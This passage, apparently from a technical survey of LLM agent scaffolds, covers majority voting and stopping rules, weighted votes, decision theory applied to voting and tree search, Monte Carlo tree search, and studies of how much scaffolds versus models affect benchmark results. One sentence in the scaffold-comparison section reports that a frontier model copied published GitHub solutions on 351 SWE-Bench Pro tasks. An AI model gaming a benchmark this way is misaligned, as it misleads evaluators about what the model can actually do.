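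Strong models have less to gain from voting on questions they already answer well. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found that 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6%, at about 15 times the cost. The study was small, and its evidence about counting votes is only indirect because another model call picked the consensus answer.

Majority voting can make weak models less accurate. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared a single answer with a five-sample vote on two very small models. Across eight combinations of model, numerical precision and benchmark, the vote corrected a wrong answer on 4–12.5% of problems and overturned a correct one on 3–10.5%. In one combination, voting lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points. In 80–90% of the cases where the vote overturned a correct answer, the winning answer had at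 most two of the five votes. A scaffold that chooses actions by vote could escalate when the winning action has so few votes.

### Stopping early and weighting votes

The outcome of an 11-sample vote between two actions can't change once one of them has six votes, so the code can skip the remaining calls. To skip more, it has to guess how the vote would end. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a common rule, which compares the leader's votes v₁ with the runner-up's v₂. The rule estimates the probability that the leader would stay ahead after unlimited samples as the share of a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution above one half. This is 75% after one answer, 93.8% after three identical answers and 96.9% after four, so with a 95% threshold the code stops at four.

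Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, use past data on how a model's answers tend to split. If there are two possible answers and the commoner one has probability p, the code stops when the leader is ahead by at least

log((1 − δ) / δ) / log(p / (1 − p))

votes, where 1 − δ is the required confidence. For a 70–30 split and 95% confidence the formula gives 3.5, so the code waits for a lead of four. It then picks the commoner answer 96.7% of the time and needs 9.3 calls on average. A fixed vote of 11 picks it 92.2% of the time.

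Huang and colleagues also simulated a harder case, with eight possible answers, the most common of which had a probability of 50%. At a 95% threshold, their rule used 12.4 samples on average and identified the most common answer 96.4% of the time, while the Beta rule used 24.6 samples and identified it 99.5% of the time. At a 70% threshold, the Beta rule stopped after one sample, as expected from the 75% figure, and was right only half the time.

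The most common answer among the samples can be wrong. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it was right in 87.6% of cases, while the right answer was among the two most common in 93.3%.

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, report similar savings with another stopping rule. On MATH-500, an average of three samples from the open model GPT-OSS-20B did as well as a fixed ten, and an average of about ten did as well as a fixed 100. They also compared voting with selection by score and with random choice, using five answers to each problem from the 2025 AIME competition. Voting chose the right answer 85.4% of the time, language-model judges 81–83%, reward models about 80% and random choice 76.3%.

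Votes can also be weighted, as when Komiyama and colleagues mix answers from several models by drawing each model with a chosen probability. With unlimited samples, GPT-OSS-20B alone scored 90.0% on the same competition and a weaker model scored 73.0%, while the best mixture of the two scored 93.3%, a gain of one problem out of 30. In a stricter test, they chose weights on the 2024 problems and applied them to the 2025 problems. The mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 combinations of three models.

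Another option is to weight each vote by a confidence score. In *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025), each candidate answer starts with a score of 1. A vote with confidence C multiplies the score of the answer it supports by C and the score of every other answer by (1 − C)/(K − 1), where K is the number of possible answers. Suppose three replies propose a voucher with confidence 0.6 and two propose a refund with confidence 0.9:

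voucher: 0.6³ × 0.1² = 0.0022

refund: 0.9² × 0.4³ = 0.0518

The refund wins with 96% of the total, although only a minority of samples chose it. The code stops sampling when one answer's share passes a threshold. Across five benchmarks and two small models, the practical version that used the fewest calls cut the average from 16.0 to 6.7 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

The weights help only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. On GPQA, confidence barely tracked correctness, and accuracy fell by about two points. Aghazadeh and colleagues prove that if confidence favours a wrong answer strongly enough, adding samples makes the method converge on an error. Wang and colleagues found that weighting by the model's own probabilities did not improve accuracy (74.1%, against 74.4% for an unweighted vote), because PaLM gave right and wrong replies similar probabilities.

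A vote weighted by scores can pick the wrong answer even when the scores are perfect. Suppose the right answer scores 1 and appears in 10% of samples, and a half-right answer scores 0.5 and appears in 30%. Multiplying frequency by score gives 0.10 and 0.15, so the half-right answer wins however many samples the code draws. Best-of-N with the same scores would pick the right answer if it appeared in any of the samples. Di and colleagues prove that, for any increasing weight function, a weighted vote can fail this way when the right answer is rare enough.

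### The utility function behind a vote

A vote has no utilities in its code, but Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that it is equivalent to a rule that does. Treat the share of samples that give answer b as the probability that b is correct. Let the utility of returning a be 1 if it matches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Then

EU(a) = Σ share(b) × [1 if a = b, else 0] = share(a)

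and the answer with the highest expected utility is the one with the most votes. The vote therefore maximises expected utility only under two assumptions. The sampling shares must be reasonable beliefs, and every error must be equally bad.

The refund claim violates the assumption about errors. Suppose seven of ten replies classify the claim as valid and propose a refund, and the other three classify it as invalid and propose a refusal. The share of replies that classify it as valid matches the earlier probability of 0.7.

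| Cost of a wrong refund | Refund | Refuse | Escalate | Lowest expected cost | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 280 | 80 | refund | refund |
| 2,000 | 600 | 280 | 80 | escalate | refund |

At the higher cost, the majority vote still selects a refund, which costs 520 more on average than escalating. The stakes can affect the vote only by changing the replies. If the prompt mentions the 2,000, some replies may propose escalation, but then the model's weights determine how much caution is enough.

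An engineer can keep the samples and change the utility. Hariri and colleagues give a general rule that scores each candidate by its average utility across all the samples. With the refund table as the utility, this is the expected-cost calculation again. Bertsch and colleagues separate the candidates from the samples used as evidence, so the code can consider escalation even if no reply proposed it, and in this example it would escalate.

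The assumption about beliefs is harder to satisfy. If the model assigns the claim a 70% chance of being valid, and each reply gives the likelier verdict, then all ten replies will be "valid". The share of "valid" replies is 1, the calculated cost of a refund is 0, and the code refunds even when a wrong refund costs 2,000. According to *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), the samples estimate which answer the model is most likely to give. Asking the model for a probability in each reply and averaging the results comes closer to a belief about the claim.

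### Sharpening a mixed disposition

Suppose a model takes one box in Newcomb's problem in 70% of independent samples. An 11-sample vote takes one box if at least six samples do, which has probability

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11 = 0.922

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 11 samples. Two systems that run this vote separately make the same choice with probability 0.922² + 0.078², or 85.6%. Two single samples agree 58% of the time.

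| Samples per vote | System takes one box | Two systems agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 72.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 85.6% |

Agreement between two systems doesn't by itself make one's choice evidence about the other's. If everyone knows the 70% figure, the second system has a 92.2% chance of taking one box whatever the first chooses. A predictor with the same knowledge but without the random seeds would always guess one box. It would be right 92.2% of the time, and the opaque box would be full whichever action the vote returned.

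One system's choice becomes evidence when the disposition is uncertain. Suppose two systems with the same weights play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. The model cooperates on either 70% or 30% of calls, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Given that one system makes a certain choice, the other now makes the same choice with probability 58% for single samples and 85.6% for votes. The evidential values are

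single sample: cooperate 0.58 × 3 = 1.74; defect 0.42 × 4 + 0.58 × 1 = 2.26

11-sample vote: cooperate 0.856 × 3 = 2.57; defect 0.144 × 4 + 0.856 × 1 = 1.43

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends defecting if both systems use one sample and cooperating if both use the vote. Causal decision theory recommends defecting in both cases, since defecting yields a payoff 1 higher whatever the other system does. An engineer who raises N to reduce noise also changes how strongly the choices of two copies are correlated.

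As with best-of-N, the result changes if the 70% is an average over different phrasings. Suppose the model takes one box on 90% of calls for three-quarters of phrasings and on 10% of calls for the rest. The average is still 70%, but the majority vote takes one box only 75% of the time, because it almost always takes both boxes for the remaining quarter of phrasings. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that correlated samples can turn extra votes into a confident shared error. The same correlation makes copies more likely to choose the same option. Two systems that receive the same phrasing agree 82% of the time with single samples and 99.9% with 11-sample votes.

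### Voting on premises or on conclusions

A vote on answers ignores the reasons behind them. For example, three replies to Newcomb's problem might all hold that taking one box is right only if the predictor is reliable and the evidence an action gives about an outcome counts even when the action doesn't cause that outcome.

| Reply | The predictor is reliable | Uncaused evidence counts | Conclusion |
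|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | one box |
| B | yes | no | two boxes |
| C | no | yes | two boxes |
| Majority | yes | yes | two boxes |

Voting on conclusions leads the system to take two boxes, while voting on each premise and then applying the shared rule leads it to take one. Philosophers call this conflict the discursive dilemma. If the scaffold saves the majority's view on each premise but acts on the majority's conclusion, its log will show a system that accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them, which none of the replies did.

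Premise voting can even overrule a unanimous conclusion. This can happen if taking one box also requires a third condition, that the predictor modelled the whole system and not just the bare model. If each of three replies rejects a different condition, all three replies take both boxes. But each condition is accepted by two of the three replies, so premise voting takes one box.

Neither voting on conclusions nor voting on premises is always more accurate. Suppose each of 11 replies judges each of the two original premises correctly 70% of the time, independently. If both premises are true, a single reply reaches the right conclusion 49% of the time, a vote on conclusions is right about 47% of the time, and a vote on premises is right 85% of the time (0.922²). If only one premise is true, taking two boxes is right, and a vote on conclusions reaches that answer 98.5% of the time, compared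 with 92.8% for a vote on premises.

Replies can also use different decision theories. Suppose that on each of three earlier problems, one reply uses evidential decision theory, one causal decision theory and one functional decision theory.

| Reply | Newcomb's problem | Toxoplasmosis | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | refrain | both boxes |
| Causal | both boxes | pet | both boxes |
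| Functional | one box | pet | large box only |
| Majority | one box | pet | both boxes |

On the first two problems, the system makes the same choices as a functional decision theory agent, although only one reply in three reasons that way. With transparent boxes, it chooses differently from such an agent. Its choices across all the problems match none of the replies, but they do match those of a scaffold that scores single actions with the procedure question described earlier. An observer could reasonably conclude that the system uses that method, though neither the code nor any of the replies does.

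### Cycles in pairwise tournaments

Some scaffolds ask which of two candidates is better and let the winner face the next one. Suppose three replies rank the customer-service actions as follows:

- Reply A: refund, voucher, escalate
- Reply B: voucher, escalate, refund
- Reply C: escalate, refund, voucher

A refund beats a voucher by two votes to one, a voucher beats escalation, and escalation beats a refund. If the code compares refund with voucher first, the refund wins and then loses to escalation. The action left out of the first comparison always wins. Code that compares the actions in alphabetical order would therefore send every such customer a voucher.

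Three random rankings of three options produce a cycle about 5.6% of the time. Replies from one model are usually more alike than random rankings, so cycles among them are probably rarer. A single judge can also produce a cycle if it weighs cost in one comparison and customer satisfaction in another. Comparing every pair and counting wins removes the effect of comparison order, but a cycle still leaves a three-way tie. The Bradley–Terry fit that DeLLMa uses would give the three actions equal utilities, so the choice would depend on the tie-breaking rule.

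Fixed scores cannot produce a cycle, because numbers have an order. In range voting, each reply scores every option and the code adds up the scores. Bertsch and colleagues show that this too is a form of expected-utility selection. Suppose reply A gives the refund 10, the voucher 9 and escalation 0, reply B gives them 0, 10 and 2, and reply C gives them 9, 1 and 10. The voucher wins with 20, ahead of the refund with 19 and escalation with 12. But the replies may use the scale differently. If reply B had given its top option, the voucher, 8 instead of 10, the refund would have won.

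## Tree search over simulated futures

The selection rules so far pick one action at a time. Many tasks take several moves, and a first move may be good only because of what it makes possible later. A tree search simulates sequences of moves before choosing the first one. It uses the same Bellman equation that Vatsa and Eiers solved in advance for telephone support, but applies it only to the current situation, usually with a language model's predictions in place of counted frequencies.

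A chess program can try moves on a copy of the board, but a customer-service agent can't unsend a message. Li lists goal-oriented dialogue as a task with irreversible actions. To search ahead, the scaffold for such an agent needs a world model that predicts what would follow each action. This is often the same language model with a different prompt.

### One search, step by step

*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, LWM-Planner, that runs the following search before every real action.

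1. A model call proposes up to four actions.
2. For each action, another call predicts the next observation, the immediate reward and whether the episode ends.
3. The code adds the action and the predicted observation to a copy of the history, then repeats the first two steps from there until the tree is three moves deep.
4. At the deepest level (the leaves), a third kind of call estimates the total future reward.
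5. The code passes the values back up the tree, and the system carries out the first action with the highest value.

The real observation then arrives and the search starts again. The fifth step uses the recursion

Q(x, a) = r − λ + γ × V(x′)

where x is the history so far, r is the predicted reward for action a, and x′ is the history extended by a and its predicted observation. The discount γ (0.99 here) makes later rewards count slightly less, and the penalty λ (0.02) favours short solutions. V(x′) is 0 if the episode has ended and the model's estimate if x′ is a leaf. Everywhere else it is the highest Q among the next actions.

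One of the test environments is a text version of Frozen Lake, a grid of ice with holes that end the episode. Suppose the tree is two moves deep, γ is 0.9 and there is no step penalty. Moving right leads to solid ice, and the best move from there leads to a leaf worth 0.8, so Q is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. Moving down leads into a hole, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, so Q is −1 and the agent moves right. But the world model may wrongly predict that moving down leads to solid ice and then a leaf worth 0.9. Moving down then scores 0.729, and the agent falls in.

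LWM-Planner tries to prevent such errors by learning facts. After each episode, a model call writes short statements such as "hole@(1,1)". The scaffold keeps those that improve predictions when it replays the episode and includes them in every later planning prompt.

A full search takes up to 21 proposals, 84 simulated steps and 64 leaf estimates, a total of 169 model calls per action. Each simulated step returns a single prediction, which is risky when outcomes vary. If a message pleases 60% of customers (worth 10) and angers the other 40% (worth −100), the most likely outcome is worth 10 but the average is −34. *PlanU* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier tree-search agents, none of which explicitly handled uncertainty in the environment.

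Holt and colleagues compared the planner with ReAct, an agent that writes a thought and then an action without any search. They also gave ReAct the learned facts. ALFWorld is a set of 134 text-based household tasks.

| Agent | Frozen Lake return | ALFWorld tasks solved | ALFWorld return | ALFWorld tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −265.2 | 100.0% | 5.00 | 35,530 |
| ReAct with learned facts | 20.2 | 98.5% | 8.53 | 74,419 |
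| LWM-Planner | 31.8 | 91.8% | 10.42 | 827,931 |

Return adds up all rewards over 300 steps, so an agent that finishes a task quickly can earn the reward several times. The planner therefore found shorter solutions on ALFWorld, but it failed more tasks altogether and used 23 times as many tokens as ReAct. On Frozen Lake, most of the improvement over ReAct came from the facts. Adding search to the facts gained about 12 more points, and the confidence intervals overlap.

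Deeper search was not reliably better either. In a crafting game, the planner averaged 294 when it searched one move deep and 119 when it searched three moves deep, but the intervals were too wide to tell which depth was better.

### Choosing which branch to explore

LWM-Planner expands every proposed action to the same depth, while Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) simulates some branches more than others. MCTS repeats four phases. Selection follows a path down the existing tree, expansion adds new actions at the end of that path, and the rollout plays on from there to a final result. Backpropagation then updates the average value and visit count of every node on the path.

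The usual selection formula is UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees), which *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) credits to Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006). The search follows the branch with the highest

Q(a) + c × √(ln N / n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of branch a so far, n(a) is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to its parent. The second term is large for branches with few visits, and the constant c sets its weight. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025) uses c = 2 to explore reasoning steps about images.

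Suppose branch A averages 0.6 over eight visits, branch B averages 0.5 over two, and c is 1. Their scores are 1.14 and 1.57, so the next simulation goes to B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a variant called PUCT, which replaces the second term with

c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

where P(a) is the probability that the language model itself gives to step a. If the model gives A 95% and B 5%, the scores become 0.93 and 0.55, and the next simulation goes to A. With PUCT, the weights influence which futures the search examines as well as what happens in them.

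Visit counts are also less meaningful for text than for board games, because two branches can express the same idea in different words and UCT counts them separately. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) replaces these with learned counts that carry over between related reasoning steps, and reports better results than a strong MCTS baseline on mathematics with tools and on search tasks.

### When search beats a single run

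Most early tree-search agents date from 2023. Tree of Thoughts explored partial solutions breadth-first or depth-first, and Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) combined MCTS with tool use and reflection on failures. RAP used one language model as both reasoner and world model. With RAP, a 33-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning on block-stacking puzzles, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026). Tree search also considerably raised success rates on web navigation benchmarks, according to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026).

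The original argument for search was that a single chain of reasoning follows one path and cannot backtrack. Newer reasoning models often reconsider earlier steps within one long run, so search has lost part of that advantage. The remaining advantage depends heavily on the world model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a 2025 system in which a language model translated the rules of games into Python and MCTS searched over the resulting program. A program that implements the rules correctly makes no prediction errors, however deep the tree. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the games tested.

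A language model's errors accumulate as it simulates further ahead. If each step is right 95% of the time, three steps in a row are right 86% of the time and twenty steps 36%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes this problem and cites a system that recovered much of the lost value by learning the environment's actual rules. Holt and colleagues found that deeper search did not improve Tree of Thoughts' results on Frozen Lake. Its normalised return stayed between −51 and −62 as depth rose from one to five, while the tokens per action rose almost tenfold.

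Search also needs a large enough token budget. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, ran two search methods on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. With 3,000 tokens per problem, MCTS on the larger model produced no answer for 74% of MATH-500 problems. With 10,000 tokens, that fell to 31%. The other method merges similar branches to save tokens. It found answers sooner but then ran out of branches, using about 2,000 tokens whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000.

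These models are small, and a tree that fails with them might work with stronger ones. But the results agree with *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, which concludes from earlier work that a tree structure alone doesn't guarantee substantial gains. Search seems most worthwhile when simulation is accurate, mistakes have serious consequences and the budget is large.

### Sequential decision theories

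The question of which probabilities to use now comes up at every node of the tree. The sequential versions of the evidential and causal theories that Everitt and colleagues define share one recursion:

V(x, a) = Σ P(o | …) × [u(o) + V(x a o)]

The sum runs over the possible observations o, u(o) is the utility of each, and x a o is the history x followed by a and o. V(x a o) is the value of continuing from there with the action the agent would choose. The theories fill the gap in P(o | …) differently, and the difference lies in their beliefs about the hidden state h:

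action-evidential: P(o | x, a) = Σ P(h | x, a) × P(o | h, x, a)

policy-evidential: P(o | x, a, π) = Σ P(h | x, a, π) × P(o | h, x, a, π)

causal: P(o | x, do(a)) = Σ P(h | x) × P(o | h, x, a)

Here π is the agent's plan for every later situation. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence about the world, while a policy-evidential agent also treats its later choices as evidence. This distinction doesn't arise in causal decision theory, because intervening on a later action gives no evidence about the present.

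Everitt and colleagues illustrate the split with a longer toxoplasmosis problem. The agent has a 50% chance of carrying the parasite, which has a utility of -10. It can first see a doctor who cures the parasite, at a utility of -4. Without the doctor, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten 20% of the time and otherwise falls ill at once. Petting the kitten has a utility of 1. In the agent's model, infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%.

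An action-evidential agent would refrain from petting. If it skips the doctor, it has a 40% chance of falling ill at once. If it meets a kitten and refrains, the chance that it is infected is 1 in 21:

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) = −4.3

Seeing the doctor is worth −4, which is better than the expected value of skipping the visit, so the agent goes. A policy-evidential agent would also refrain from petting the kitten, but it treats its plan as evidence from the start. The plan lowers the probability of infection from 50% to 35%, so skipping the doctor is worth −3.5 and the agent doesn't go. A causal agent would pet the kitten. By the same formulas, skipping the doctor is worth −4.4 to this agent, so it sees the doctor.

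The policy-evidential agent treats a choice it may never face as good news. Seeing the doctor lowers utility by 4 and the disease lowers it by 5 on average, so seeing the doctor is the better policy for the population the model describes.

### When the code draws the hidden state

A scaffold can make its tree search causal or evidential by changing when it guesses the hidden facts. In the first version below, `guess_hidden` is a model call that samples those facts from the history, and `simulate` plays out the moves and returns the total utility:

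    worlds = [guess_hidden(history) for _ in range(100)]
    q = {a: mean(simulate(h, history, a) for h in worlds)
         for a in actions}

The code draws the worlds before it considers any action, and every branch uses the same list. In Newcomb's problem both actions therefore face the same boxes, as they did with the shared question, so this search is causal and takes both. The second version guesses afresh on each branch:

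    q = {a: mean(simulate(guess_hidden(history + [a]), history, a)
                 for _ in range(100))
         for a in actions}

The prompt includes the action, so the model predicts the outcome given the news that the agent took it. In Newcomb's problem, a model that draws on the predictor's record therefore favours taking only one box, and the search is evidential. A policy-evidential version would also put the plan for later moves in the prompt.

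Choosing later moves separately for each world in the list can also make the agent undervalue information. In a standard puzzle, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other, and the agent can listen before opening one. Suppose the agent can also wait, and that the treasure is worth 10, the tiger −100, listening −1 and waiting 0. If `simulate` picks the best later move separately in each world, it always opens the right door next. Waiting then totals 10 and listening 9, so the agent never listens. The code has to choose later moves based on what the agent will have observed, averaging over all the worlds that fit those observations.

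Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a system close to the causal version (*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*). A language model writes short programs for the initial state, the effects of actions, the observations and the rewards. The scaffold samples possible hidden states from the first program, and a conventional planner uses these samples to choose an action. After each real action and observation, the scaffold updates the samples. A standard update of this kind gives more weight to states that made the observation likely, and ignores how likely an agent in each state was to take the action.

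That makes it more thoroughly causal than the causal theory of Everitt and colleagues, in which past actions still count as evidence. With the earlier illness rates, an agent that has petted a kitten has a 20% chance of infection by their formulas and 10% by the standard update. The difference also matters inside a tree, because each simulated action becomes part of the past one level further down. Suppose the illness appears one step after the petting. Their causal formula gives 100 for petting at the first step, but at the second step the history includes the petting, so the illness rate is 20%. Petting therefore scores −1,900 and refraining −500, the same as for an evidential agent.

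| Source of the hidden state | Illness at once | Illness one step later |
|---|---|---|
| One set of draws before the tree, kept throughout | pet | pet |
| Fresh draws at each node, before the current action (their causal formula) | pet | refrain |
| Fresh draws at each node, after the current action (action-evidential) | refrain | refrain |

An engineer who wants causal behaviour should therefore sample the worlds once and reuse them. What the code samples also matters. Everitt and colleagues show that moving uncertainty from the hidden state to the environment's randomness changes what a causal agent does, but not what an evidential one does. They know of no general principle for deciding where the uncertainty belongs. If the code samples the customer's mood in advance but leaves the contents of a box to the simulator, the search may be causal about the mood and evidential about the box.

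LWM-Planner's simulator prompt contains the history, the learned facts and the action, with no separate hidden state. The model predicts the result afresh on each branch, which is the evidential arrangement. In Newcomb's problem, it could predict $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the opaque box's contents would differ between branches of the same tree. A model that reasons causally might instead assume the same contents on both branches. The leaf estimator's input also includes the simulated actions as part of the history, so its values could be evidential even if the simulator's predictions were not.

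### Predicting the agent's own later moves

The value of a first move depends on what the agent will do next, so the search has to predict that too. Everitt and colleagues give a case in which the agent may look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, looking and then taking only that box, whatever it contains, has a policy-evidential value of 990,000, the same as taking one box without looking. But an evidential agent that sees a full box will take both, as in the transparent-box version. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look because they would not carry out the plan to take one box.

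LWM-Planner's search assumes that the agent will later make the best move found, because each inner node takes the highest Q among its children. A search can instead sample later moves from the model and average the results, as MCTS does in its rollouts.

The two predictions can lead to different first moves. In the earlier refund claim, an immediate refund costs 60 on average. Inspecting the receipt first costs 41.8 if the search assumes the best later move: refund after "genuine" and escalate after "doubtful".

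Now suppose the model is too lenient. Even after "doubtful" it refunds nine times in ten, at an average cost of 155, and otherwise escalates. Its later move then costs about 147 on average instead of 80, and the earlier sum becomes

5 + 0.69 × 17.4 + 0.31 × 147 = 62.7

The search now prefers the immediate refund, since the inspection would be wasted on a model that ignores it.

| Later move predicted as | First move | Cost if the search makes the later move | Cost if the bare model makes it |
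|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found | Inspect | 41.8 | 62.7 |
| Samples from the model | Refund | 60 | 60 |

The right prediction depends on which part of the system will choose next. If the scaffold searches again after the inspection, it will escalate doubtful claims, and the optimistic prediction is correct. If it searches only once and then hands the conversation to the model, sampling is more accurate. Philosophers disagree about a similar question for people. Possibilists hold that someone should take the first step of the best course open to them, while actualists hold that they should take into account what they would actually do afterwards.

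Searching again at every step doesn't make the optimistic prediction exact. A three-move search predicts the second move by considering moves two and three. After the first move, the agent searches again and also considers move four, so it may choose differently. Everitt and colleagues note that planning with a sliding horizon is inconsistent over time in this way, whereas planning up to a fixed end date is not. An exact prediction would require running the whole later search inside the present one, at up to 169 calls each time, and that search would have to predict the searches after it.

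Taking the maximum at each node also inflates the value estimates, just as best-of-N tends to overestimate the option it selects, and the error can grow with every level. Sampling later moves from the model avoids this bias, but the estimate for each first move then depends on the model's usual behavior, including habits the search is meant to correct.

### What the leaves contribute

With a tree three moves deep, and leaving out the step penalties, the value of a first move is

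Q = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ V(leaf)

With γ at 0.99, the leaf estimate has a weight of 0.97. An ALFWorld task gives a reward only when the agent finishes it, which took LWM-Planner about eight steps on the three tasks that Holt and colleagues examined most closely. For the first five steps, the reward is beyond the end of the tree. If the simulator predicts no reward before then, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are all zero and the step penalties are the same on every branch, so the leaf estimates alone determine the move. Those estimates come from the model's weights.

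On Frozen Lake, the agent can rely more on the search because a fall brings an immediate penalty of 1. A tree one move deep is enough to avoid a known hole, whatever the leaf estimates are.

Deeper trees rely less on the leaf estimates and more on the simulator, which in LWM-Planner is the same language model that makes those estimates. Moving the judgement into code requires a world model that is itself code, such as the translated game rules. *GATS* (2026) partly does this. Its search predicts the effects of actions from written rules and learned statistics, and uses a language model only for unfamiliar situations.

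## How far the written rule governs the system's choices

In LWM-Planner, the code picks the action with the highest value, but the language model supplies nearly every number used to compute that value. Researchers can measure how much the scaffold and the model each matter by running one model in several scaffolds and several models in one scaffold. Five studies from 2026 did this, and their findings differ widely. The scaffold accounts for 0.3% of the variance in results in one study, but matters almost eight times as much as the model in another.

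### Swapping the model and the scaffold separately

Ríos-García and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds, on tasks from eight areas of science. They also estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each area from short test questions, then used a statistical model to predict success on the full tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical model explained, the type and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The paper's abstract gives 41.4% as the share for the base model as a whole, although the figure covers only reasoning ability.

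The two scaffolds differ only in how the model writes its tool calls, so the 1.5% measures the effect of a change of format. In a stronger intervention, the code inserted steps from an earlier successful run into the conversation before a new attempt. One or two steps were enough to improve results on well-defined tasks such as building a machine-learning pipeline. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions, results improved only when the code inserted nearly the whole run.

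Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tested three open-weight models in three coding scaffolds on 642 programming tasks, running each combination once per task.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task explained 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.65%, and the scaffold 0.29%. Most of the rest was variation between runs of the same task. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

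Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice between comparable models. In their best-known example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard scaffold.

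The 9.5-point gap comes from a vendor's leaderboard, not a controlled experiment, and some of it may reflect flaws in the benchmark. When Dan and colleagues audited the original tasks, they found that one frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Two scaffolds that give a model different access to the web could therefore produce different scores even if the systems program equally well.

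Zhang and colleagues' own experiment avoids some of these problems. They ran three models on 100 coding tasks, twice each, in three increasingly sophisticated scaffolds. The simplest had no retries or checks, while the most sophisticated compressed the history, checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
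| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. The best model was different in each scaffold, but some of the margins were only 0.5 points, and chance could easily reverse them.

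*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) measured compliance with rules rather than success at a task. Huyut built a simulated bank whose manual paraphrases European consumer and money-laundering law, and ran four open models through 156 customer cases in each of five scaffolds. The first scaffold, a pipeline, looks everything up in advance and asks the model for one structured decision. The second, a tool loop, lets the model choose its own lookups. The other three are variants of the tool loop. One makes the manual available only through search, one adds a long customer history, and one adds a reviewer, which is a second call to the same model that can block an action.

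| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Manual by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

The figures are the share of cases handled correctly. The scaffold changed Qwen's score by up to 11.5 points, enough to move it from first to last among the four models, and made no detectable difference to DeepSeek-v4.1-flash. A test of whether the effect differed between models gave p = 0.07, so the difference is suggestive but not established.

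In the MedicalHarness study, Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. An interaction means that a scaffold suits some models better than others.

On two of the four kinds of task, the scaffolds differed mainly in how often the system answered. Among questions that the system answered under every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06, while answer rates differed by up to 0.54. One scaffold ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. In such cases the scaffold has a large effect on the score but almost no effect on what the system would have decided.

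### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the percentages are percentages of. Dan and colleagues' 0.29% is a share of the variance in single attempts, which succeed or fail mostly because of the task and luck. Wang and colleagues' 12% is a share of the variance in average scores, where much of that luck has cancelled out. Applying the second method to the published averages makes the studies easier to compare:

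| Study | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues, without repeated-run variance | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| Huyut | 25% | 33% | 42% |
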